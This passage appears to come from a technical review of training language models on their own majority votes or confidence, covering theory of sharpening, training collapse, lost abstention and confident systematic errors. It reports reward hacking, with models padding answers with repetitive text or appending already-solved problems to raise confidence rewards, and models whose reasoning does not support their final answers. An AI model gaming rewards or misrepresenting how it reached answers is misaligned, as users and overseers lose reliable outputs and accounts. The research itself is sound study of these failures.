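Their usual setting was 8 rollouts, so few that the winner can easily change from one majority vote to the next. If a model answers a question with 1932 55% of the time and 1934 the other 45%, 1934 wins 38% of majority votes with 9 rollouts, about 16% with 101, and fewer than 0.1% with 1,001.

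Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these chance results from cases where the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that the chance of a vote going against the more probable answer is at most

exp(−2m × (ρ − ½)²),

where m is the number of rollouts and ρ is the probability of the correct answer. Additional rollouts soon remove this kind of variation, but they cannot correct a false answer that is in the lead. They make matters worse on such a question, because the vote then has less chance of picking the true answer by luck.

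A lucky early vote can change which answer training ends up favoring. If 1934 wins the first vote, a full step at β = 1 raises its probability from 45% to 69%, and it then has an 89% chance of winning the next vote among 9 rollouts. Voting among only a few rollouts can therefore move training toward a true answer that was narrowly behind, or away from one that was narrowly ahead.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, replace the actual vote with an average over all possible votes, so that an answer's reward is its chance of winning, with ties shared equally. This means they do not need to assume that the same answer always wins. They prove that if there are finitely many possible outputs, each with nonzero probability, and one is more probable than any other, that output ends with a probability of 1. The result holds for two or more rollouts.

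Their argument compares the leading answer with a rival. For every set of rollouts in which the rival gets more votes than the leader, swapping the two counts gives a more probable set. The leader therefore has the higher average reward, and the ratio of its probability to the rival's grows at every step. This growth can be much slower than in the table above. With two rollouts, an answer's average reward equals its probability, so a full step at β = 1 raises the probability of 1932 from 0.40 to only 0.42 (counting the other years as one answer).

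Chen and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover training with sampled votes. The proof by He and colleagues does, but only by assuming that the winning answer never changes. Neither proof shows what happens with eight rollouts when the vote on a question is close.

### A fixed reference model

In both proofs, the reference model is updated along with the policy, so each KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves in the next step. In ordinary GRPO, the reference model stays fixed. He and colleagues also use a fixed reference in their first equation, but they replace it with the current policy later in the derivation.

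If the reference stays fixed instead of being replaced, and the winner never changes, the best policy is the same at every step, with the winner's starting odds multiplied by e^(1/β) only once. In the bridge example with β = 1, the probability of 1932 rises to 0.64 and stays there. With β = 0.5 it stops at 0.83, and with β = 0.1 at 0.9999. He et al. tried a penalty of 0.005, for which the stopping point is practically 1, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

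GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the stopping point. If a fraction f of the rollouts give the winning answer, each of those rollouts has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). That is 0.33 when 90% agree and 1.73 when 25% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that a weak and possibly wrong consensus therefore influences training disproportionately. In He and colleagues' derivation, every winning answer instead gets the same factor of e^(1/β).

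Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where GRPO leads when the reference is fixed and the reward checks answers for correctness. The algebra needs only a reward of 0 or 1, so it also applies to a vote that the same answer always wins. If p is the current probability of that answer, then after the next full step

odds = starting odds × exp(1 ÷ (β × √(p(1 − p) + ε))),

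where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh shows that, under mild assumptions, the probability settles at a fixed point above its starting value. With β = 2, 1932 settles at about 0.66, compared with 0.52 if the rewards are not divided by their standard deviation. With β = 1 it goes from 0.40 to 0.84, 0.91 and 0.96, and then to a value indistinguishable from 1.

A strong KL penalty with a fixed reference model can thus keep a false answer from gaining all of the probability, but it limits true answers in the same way.

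### Accuracy and confident errors over many questions

When the theorem is applied to each question in a set, accuracy goes to 100% on questions where the true answer is the most probable at the start, and to zero on the rest. Overall accuracy therefore tends to the share of questions in the first group, which is the accuracy the starting model would get by majority vote with many samples. On every other question, the model ends up giving one false answer with a probability close to 1, so its errors are both confident and systematic.

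In an invented set of 100 questions, 60 start with a probability of 0.60 on the true answer, and the other 40 are like the bridge question.

| | Before training | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected right answers | 50 | 60 |
| Expected wrong answers | 50 | 40 |
| Questions with a false answer at 0.95 or more | 0 | 40 |

Accuracy rises by ten percentage points, while confident errors rise from 0 to 40. If 40 questions are easier and 60 are like the bridge question, accuracy falls from 45% to 40% and there are 60 confident errors.

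The trained model makes no more mistakes than a majority vote among the starting model's samples. But a user of the starting model could also see how divided the vote was and be wary of an answer with only 40% support. After training, all samples for a question give the same answer. If confidence means the share of samples that give an answer, it is 100% every time, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and expected calibration error equals the error rate, 0.40 in the table.

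This calculation assumes that the model keeps a separate list of probabilities for each question, but in a real model, training on one question changes the answers to others. According to *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), sharpening alone cannot be expected to make the majority right on a question where the dominant answer was wrong, or to systematically produce right answers where no sample was right. The paper's own training method, which uses no answer key, did both on mathematics problems, so sharpening each question separately cannot explain all of its gains.

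Wang and colleagues also found departures from the predicted limit. After they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 mathematics problems with majority-vote labels, the model could still solve about 90% of the problems that its first vote had got right, and it had learned to solve some others. The departure was much worse in one experiment by He and colleagues, who collected votes once on 1,024 prompts and kept training on those fixed votes until agreement was complete. Accuracy on three separate mathematics tests fell to zero, though the theorem does not cover questions outside the training set.

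### What happens to "I don't know"

A majority vote counts "I don't know" like any other answer, provided that the program counting the votes recognises it. Suppose the model initially answers 1932 with probability 0.40, "I don't know" with probability 0.35 and the correct year, 1934, with probability 0.25. These are the numbers from the first table with different labels. After three full steps at β = 1, the model abstains in 4% of samples, down from 35%, and gives the false year in 93%, up from 40%.

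If "I don't know" starts with probability 0.40, the false answer 1932 with 0.35 and the correct answer with 0.25, training removes both answers and the model ends up always abstaining. It no longer hallucinates on this question, but it also never gives the correct answer.

Abstention is more likely to win the vote when the errors are scattered. For example, a model that does not know someone's birthday might say so 10% of the time and give no single date more than 2% of the time. In a large enough vote, "I don't know" wins. If the model never abstains, some date wins instead, and training turns the scattered errors into a systematic one. A date that starts at 2% passes 95% after seven full steps at β = 1.

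The wording of an abstention also matters. If a model abstains in three different wordings, each with a probability of 0.15, each one loses to the answer "1932" at 0.30 unless the program groups them. He and colleagues' program reads the answer from a marked box, so an abstention written outside the box isn't counted. The program also can't count votes among long answers, because two biographies of the same person will almost never match word for word, even if both are entirely true.

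A reward that uses an answer key can treat abstention quite differently. *TIAR* (2026), a paper about training models to abstain, examines a reward that subtracts one point for a wrong answer. Under this reward, abstaining earns more on average than answering whenever fewer than half of the model's attempted answers are right. In the example with "I don't know" at 0.35, only 38% of attempted answers are right (0.25 out of 0.65), so this reward would favor abstention, while the majority-vote reward trains the model to stop abstaining.

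### Rewards for confidence

He and colleagues extend their analysis to other intrinsic rewards by writing them all in one form:

r = ψ(σ × average of H(q, π)), with H(q, π) = −Σᵥ q(v) log π(v).

H is the cross-entropy between π, the model's distribution, and q, a distribution chosen for comparison. It is small when π gives high probability to outcomes that are likely under q. The sign σ determines whether the reward rises or falls with H, and ψ is any increasing function.

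| Reward | Comparison distribution q | Sign σ |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Equal probability for every token | +1 |
| Token entropy | The model's own next-token distribution | −1 |
| Average log-probability | All probability on the token actually written | −1 |
| Sequence probability | The same, with a ψ that turns the average into a product | −1 |
| Majority vote (unlimited rollouts) | All probability on the answer given | −1 |

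He and colleagues argue that, for the rewards with a negative sign, a more probable response also earns a higher reward. If so, each full step multiplies the ratio of the more probable response's probability to the less probable one's by exp(reward gap ÷ β), so the ratio grows. They call this a proof sketch.

The premise holds when the reward is sequence probability but can fail when it is average log-probability. For example, a two-token response with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of 0.64, while a ten-token response with 0.9 per token has a total of only about 0.35. The longer response still gets the higher reward under average log-probability because its per-token probability is higher.

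It can also fail for token entropy. Suppose a model begins with "In" with probability 0.6 and then chooses evenly between two years, so each of those responses has probability 0.30. With probability 0.4 it begins with "Around", and then gives one year with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The likelier "Around" response has probability 0.28, less than either "In" response, but it gets a higher reward because a 70–30 choice has lower entropy than an even one (0.61 against 0.69).

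He and colleagues leave self-certainty out of the sketch because the model's distribution can be far from uniform at each step of even a very improbable response. They expect self-certainty to make the model more decisive, but they do not prove which response it will settle on. The sketch therefore leaves open whether self-certainty, token entropy or average log-probability always strengthens the initially leading answer. Their experiments also showed that a model can raise some confidence rewards by producing repetitive text.

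Even with sequence probability, the favoured response may not contain the most common answer. Suppose the correct year is 1934, and a model gives it in twelve different wordings with probability 0.05 each, but writes one particular sentence giving 1932 with probability 0.20. Majority vote favours 1934, which has a total probability of 0.60, while a reward for sequence probability favours the sentence giving 1932. If the false answer is the one with many wordings, majority vote can favour it while sequence probability favours the correct answer.

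### The earlier theory of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that tilts a base model towards responses that score higher on a reward computed from that base model. Their main example is the logarithm of the probability of the whole response. The base model stays fixed, and so does the reward, whereas a majority vote changes as the policy changes. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

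π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, this squares each probability and rescales. If each answer in the bridge example were a single response, the probabilities would change from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. When the leading probabilities are close, β must be very small to concentrate nearly all the probability on the top answer. Even at β = 0.1, that answer reaches only 0.81. For their reinforcement learning guarantee, Huang, Block and colleagues therefore assume that the most probable response is more probable than every other by at least a fixed proportion.

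They also ask how many samples sharpening takes, which the majority-vote theorems do not address. The goal is a model that puts a probability of at least 1 − δ on the base model's most likely response, for all but a fraction ε of prompts. The cost depends on what they call the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

1 ÷ (probability of the most likely response).

If that response has a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only draw samples and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Drawing many responses to each prompt and fine-tuning on the most probable one comes close to this minimum. The guarantee assumes that the model being trained can represent the result.

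These results do not show that the most likely response is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues explicitly assume a link between certainty and quality, and they support it with experiments, mostly on reasoning tasks. For instance, on a set of mathematics problems, correct solutions from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

They argue that sharpening can help because finding the most likely response among all possible ones can be extremely hard, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A model may therefore contain good solutions that it rarely produces. This is plausible for a long mathematical argument but much less so for a birthday, because a program can calculate the model's probability for all 366 dates and pick the highest. For a birthday, sharpening uncovers no hidden answer and only makes the model give its most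 likely date more often.

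## What happens when models are trained this way on mathematics?

Models trained on their own votes or confidence usually give fewer wrong answers to mathematics problems at first, and some improve almost as much as they would with an answer key. If training on thousands of problems continues for long, accuracy usually collapses while the reward keeps rising. Even before the collapse, a model may stop solving some problems that it used to solve occasionally, while its average accuracy rises.

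### Early gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the problems they would later be tested on, without the answers. They used a majority-vote reward, sampling 64 solutions for each vote and using 32 of those in the GRPO update. One of the models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, so wrong answers fell from 53% of samples to 17%.

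If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, accuracy could not exceed that of the starting model's majority vote. He and colleagues estimated this ceiling at 50.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 1,024 samples per problem, but the trained model reached 68.1%. (They give the test as AIME 2024, but the scores after training match those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.) Training on some problems must therefore have improved the answers to others.

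Other groups rewarded confidence instead of agreement. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems and tested it on different ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training on true answers and training on majority votes each reached 63.6%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, which rewards low token entropy. After training on each benchmark's test problems without their answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024 and from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500.

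Huang, Shi and colleagues compared the three kinds of reward on the same models in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026). Majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 33.2% to 38.1%, close to the 38.3% reached by training on true answers. The entropy reward raised it to 35.7% and self-certainty to 34.8%.

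### What these tests count as wrong

In all of these tests, a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. It marks the response wrong if the answer is false, if it cannot find the answer in the text, or if the model abstains. A false step in the working does not lower the score when the final answer is right. The scores therefore measure wrong final answers to problems with one checkable answer, not invented facts or false citations. They also do not show whether a model stopped saying "I don't know" or never said it.

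Some of the improvement comes from the model putting its answers where the grading program can read them. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on a test of grade-school word problems before this training, mostly because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training on self-certainty, it scored 71.1%. Most of that gain probably came from learning to respond to the prompt, since a model is unlikely to learn grade-school arithmetic from its own confidence in so short a run.

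Prabhudesai and colleagues measured this effect with a control group of models that they rewarded only for using the right answer format. On AIME, format training alone raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 11.0% to 15.6%, less than a third of the rise to 27.0% with the entropy reward. Formatting explains much more of the gain on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct started at 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Format training raised it to 34.0%, and the entropy reward raised it to 40.0%. Across five models and five tests, the entropy reward beat the format reward in 22 of 25 cases, so formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement.

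The gains were much smaller on tests that depend more on knowledge. In Zuo and colleagues' main comparison of six models, majority-vote training raised MATH-500 scores by 7 to 40 percentage points, while changes on GPQA ranged from a 1.4-point loss to a 4.9-point gain. Zhao and colleagues found that training with self-certainty barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The score rose from 37.7% to 37.9%, compared with 40.3% after training with true answers.

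### The reward rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for longer on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on three other sets. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training on true answers. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

He and colleagues tried to prevent this by tuning the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of rollouts and the batch size. The last two mattered most. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted a full pass over the data with 8 or fewer. More rollouts make each vote a more reliable measure of what the model prefers, but here they also made training collapse sooner. Even with all the most stable settings combined, accuracy collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

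They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. In part of their work, they define collapse as the point where this share drops below 1%. More than 99% of rollouts are then either wrong answers that won the vote or correct answers that lost it. Since almost all rollouts agree by that stage, nearly all of them must be wrong answers that won. The model is then consistently wrong on almost every training problem while earning close to the maximum reward.

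Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw the same sequence in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two smaller training sets, majority-vote training reached about the same peak accuracy as training on true answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, while the reward and the distance from the starting model both jumped. At 16 problems per step, the model had by then trained on only 6,400 to 9,600 of the set's 17,398 problems, so repeated training on the same problems cannot explain the collapse.

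After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem. The theorem on majority voting does not predict this because it applies to each question separately. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the maximum reward, because its answers always match.

Random tokens followed by a stock answer hardly count as hallucination, because nobody would find them plausible. The period before that, when accuracy has started to fall but solutions may still look normal, is more worrying. The reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this period. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training early, which reintroduces a check against the truth.

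### How the rewards fail

He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found three patterns of failure.

Accuracy declined gradually with majority voting and self-certainty, and neither method collapsed within one pass over the data. The majority-voting reward depends only on the final answer, so the model cannot increase it just by changing the wording of its solution.

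Rewarding sequence probability led to very short answers, as expected, because that probability shrinks with almost every added token. The model became more confident while writing less and less of the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

Rewarding low token entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition. Both measures are averages over tokens, and once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30. If the model adds 200 tokens of repeated text averaging 0.02, the average for the whole response falls to 0.16, which improves the reward considerably without changing the answer.

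Zhao and colleagues found a related form of exploitation when they used self-certainty as the reward. When a fixed copy of the starting model scored the responses, the policy learned around step 100 to append another problem that it had already solved. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy did the scoring, and they concluded that a scorer that changes with the policy resists this kind of exploitation.

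That conclusion has not held up well in longer runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that prolonged training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting tested. In He and colleagues' tuning runs, self-certainty was unusually stable but brought little improvement. Training length may explain some of the disagreement, since one pass over Zhao and colleagues' 7,500 problems takes only about 59 updates. The experiments also used different models and data.

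Zhao and colleagues found one change that would help a user. After self-certainty training, the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers on MATH-500 better than it did after training on true answers. Its confidence also rose overall, but self-certainty is not a probability, so we cannot tell from these scores whether calibration improved.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 rounds, with average log-probability as the reward. They then checked whether the model answered correctly when it always picked the most likely next token.

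On 22 of the 25 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two others went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward rollout kept switching between correct and incorrect.

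For the problems the model got wrong both before and after training, this is direct evidence that training made it more confident in its existing errors and less likely to give any other answer. The sample is small, and the set-up is artificial because nobody trains a separate model for each question. But it does show the reward's effect without the influence of training on other problems.

### The number of problems

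He and colleagues also trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

This may seem surprising, because each update used 32 problems, so the smallest run went through its data 600 times and the largest just over once. He et al. suggest that training on a small set adjusts the model's answers to those particular problems without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, they found that the 32-problem model's KL divergence from the starting model was only about half that of the 512-problem model.

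Another possible reason is that under GRPO a problem stops changing the model once all its rollouts agree. With only 32 problems, the rollouts soon agree and training nearly stops. With thousands, there are still problems on which the rollouts disagree, so the vote keeps changing the model.

Small training sets also help explain the good results of 2025. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on AIME, AMC and MATH-500, none of which has more than 500 problems. To test this explanation, He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy rose and then levelled off. With the same kind of training on DAPO-17k, accuracy rose and then fell, as it usually does.

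A model can remain stable during training without correcting its errors on the training problems. He et al. also trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's vote was nearly always wrong before training. The model came to agree on false answers to these problems, although its scores on other tests improved. A developer who looks only at those other scores would miss the new systematic errors. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems comes from one small model with one batch size, so it is not a general safety limit.

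### The model and its earlier training

The starting model strongly affects how soon training collapses. He et al. compared two Qwen-family models on DAPO-17k. Reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200 for the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% throughout the run for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version improved for a while before it also collapsed.

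Larger models did not stay stable for longer. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model outlasted the 8-billion one by about 40 steps. All of these models are small by current standards, and the largest that Zuo and colleagues trained had only 32 billion parameters, so any claim about how the best current models would behave is an extrapolation.

He and colleagues propose testing a starting model by how long it takes to collapse. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training each model in full. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse by reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without one. A developer without a key would have to infer collapse from some other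 sign, such as a sudden jump in agreement.

Rahman and colleagues studied why models differ by training Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For the majority-vote and self-certainty runs, they used 1,024 problems, each of which the starting model had solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. Choosing such problems requires an answer key, so a developer without one could not give models the same advantage of training only on problems they can sometimes solve.

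Even so, majority voting produced lasting gains only for the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on both mathematics and science. On the science questions, which covered physics, chemistry and biology, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its rollouts converged on a single output. The collapse is thus not confined to mathematics. However, these questions still had checkable answers and did not require the models to produce obscure facts such as a person's birthday.

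False labels alone do not explain the failures. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues kept an answer key but replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were false, while Llama models did worse once half were false. A corrupted key still contains some true answers and stays fixed during training. A majority vote guarantees neither, because its labels change with the model.

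Rahman and colleagues attributed the difference between models to how often a solution's reasoning supports its final answer, as judged by another language model. On mathematics, Llama often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not justify it. It also reached near-perfect training rewards sooner than Qwen, but improved less on new problems. This is one of the few measurements in this line of work that covers more than the final answer, and it shows that a model can score well while giving a false account of how it reached its answers.

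Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. After Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on about 43,500 problems with full, checked reasoning, majority-vote training produced gains. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help. The gains were largest when the model was first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The improvement under an unsupervised reward therefore depended on earlier training with checked answers.

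### The self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, defines three quantities to measure how a model's errors feed back into its own rewards.

- **Reward noise** is the average gap between the reward the model receives and the one an answer key would give.
- **Self-feedback bias** is 1 minus the average gap between the reward used and the reward that the model's own rollouts would produce by themselves. It equals 1 when the model is its own only judge.
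- **Symmetry bias** shows whether the mistakes favour false answers or penalise true ones. It is the total under-reward divided by the total over-reward, minus the ratio of right to wrong answers. A negative value means too much reward for false answers.

For example, Huang, Shi and colleagues describe a remainder problem where the correct answer is 13 but the majority vote picks 4. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 4, two answer 13 and one answers 5. Majority voting gives the five a reward of 1 when they should get 0, and gives the two a reward of 0 when they should get 1. Seven of the eight rewards are wrong, so the noise is 0.875. The self-feedback bias is 1.

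The symmetry bias is 2/5 − 2/6, or about +0.07, which suggests a slight tendency to under-reward. This measure can never be negative for a majority vote on a single problem. The wrong rollouts that win the vote cannot outnumber all the wrong rollouts, so the first ratio is at least as large as the second. The measure can be negative, indicating over-reward, only when several problems are pooled. If the model also answers another problem correctly in all eight rollouts, the vote makes no new mistakes, but there are now ten right answers and six wrong ones, and the symmetry bias becomes 2/5 − 10/6, or about −1.27.

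Tan and colleagues tested which of these properties causes the damage by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately introducing errors into the rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own predictions helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

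Their remedy, called RLER, trains two models side by side on different parts of the data. Each writes eight solutions to a problem, and the pooled solutions produce a joint vote. The reward for an answer is

r = (1 − α) × (share of the pooled solutions with that answer) + α × (1 if it won the vote, otherwise 0),

where α is higher when support for the winner is stronger. If the winner has half of the solutions and α is 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.75. An answer with a 30% share gets 0.15, whereas a plain majority vote would give it nothing. The method also uses fewer of the winning solutions for training when support is weak, and at the end it merges the two models into one.

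Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on DAPO and evaluated on six other sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| A language model's judgement of the answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of rollouts with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
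| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding (best earlier method without answers) | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER closes more than half of the gap between the best earlier method and training on true answers. It works best when the two models make different mistakes. When their joint vote was wrong, reward noise was still about 50% with the selected solutions, compared with 65% with all the solutions.

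The last column contains the clearest sign of amplification in these experiments. Training with majority voting reduced the share of wrong answers from 74.3% to 67.0%, but it raised the share of problems that the model failed in all eight tries from 45.2% to 52.9%. Every method that trained without true answers, including RLER, reduced the share of problems solved at least once, while training on true answers slightly increased it. The figures do not show whether the eight wrong answers were the same, which would make them systematic errors, or different. Either way, a user who asks again is less likely to get the right answer.

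Wang and colleagues observed a similar loss on some AMC problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The starting model's majority vote was right on these problems, but the trained model failed to recover the solution and sometimes did worse than before. They attribute this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers, which can bias the whole model.

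## How can training on wrong majority answers still improve a model?

In several experiments, training a model only on problems where its majority answer was wrong improved its performance on other problems, even though it should have made the model worse if rewarding the majority answer strengthens errors. One explanation is that wrong answers to different problems change the model in unrelated ways that largely cancel out, while useful reasoning habits accumulate. But some models improve even with random rewards, and none of these experiments trained on questions about dates or names.

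### Gains on other problems

He and colleagues trained models on one problem at a time, using six MATH-500 problems where the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. They then tested the models on two other problems. The starting model got both wrong, and by the end of training both answers were right.

These two problems were atypical because they are the same two that had turned from wrong to right when He and colleagues trained on them directly, so the starting model was probably already close to solving them. The experiment also didn't track any problems that the model initially got right, so it cannot show whether any correct answers became wrong.

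The second experiment used the 32 competition problems on which the model came to agree on false answers. To find them, He and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each candidate problem and looked for wrong answers with more than 40% of the votes. During training, the majority answer was right on one or two of the 32 problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally, which could explain why these scores did not fall, but not why they rose.

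Wrong votes can severely reduce accuracy on the training problems themselves. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where nearly all of its votes were wrong. Agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

### How errors can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of a wrong vote depends on the other problems in the same update. One update adds up the gradients from a batch of B problems. Suppose we calculate it twice from the same rollouts, once with rewards from true answers and once with majority-vote rewards. Wherever the vote is right, the two gradients are identical. The difference between the two updates,

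E = G_vote − G_true,

therefore comes entirely from problems with a wrong vote. The next step is to split the vote-based update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) × G_true + E⊥.

β measures how much of the true-answer update is missing, and this shortfall mostly acts like a lower learning rate. E⊥, which Wilson and colleagues call misdirection, is at right angles to the true-answer update, so it moves the model in a different direction.

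Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 in unrelated directions have a sum of length about 10, while a hundred arrows in the same direction have a sum of length 100. If R is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_true, then

R² = ε × (s_e²/s_t²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) ÷ (1 + (B − 1)ρ_t).

Here ε is the share of wrong votes, s_e is the typical length of one problem's error, and s_t is the typical length of its true-answer gradient. One ρ term measures how much the errors point the same way across problems, and the other, ρ_t, measures this for the true-answer gradients. For example, suppose half the votes are wrong, the lengths are equal and ρ_t is 0.02.

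| Problems per update | R if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors are as aligned as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Unrelated errors become negligible in a large enough batch, even though half the votes are wrong. Errors that share a direction never do.

### Measuring the errors

Wilson and colleagues calculated these gradients for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the directions of updates using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different problems, and their cosine was 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model. The cosine between vote-based and true-answer updates was about the same, at 0.36 to 0.83. After a correction for the random choice of problems, this cosine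 was estimated at 0.997 to 1.013, with values above 1 due to sampling error.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between errors from different problems was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. The average cosine for true-answer gradients was 0.022 on problems where the majority vote was right and 0.007 on problems where it was wrong.

A wrong vote also has little immediate effect on its own problem. When each update covered 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 problems with a wrong vote, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

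One experiment tested whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number by corrupting the true-answer rewards in two ways. One method flipped rewards at random. The other flipped the same share by a rule, giving the longest correct responses a 0 and the shortest incorrect ones a 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-answer update |
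|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.97 |

Self-certainty does slightly worse than majority voting because it favours confident responses on every problem, so its errors share a direction. On the two Llama models, its cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79.

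### From one update to a training run

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority voting and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66 (20%), compared with about 7% expected from resampling alone. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. The model had trained on almost none of these problems.

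Training on true answers still worked better than training on votes. Over all 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to 77.2%. The vote-trained model also put increasing weight on false answers to its training problems. The gap between majority-vote reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in that run, but stayed at 9 or 10 in the run with true answers.

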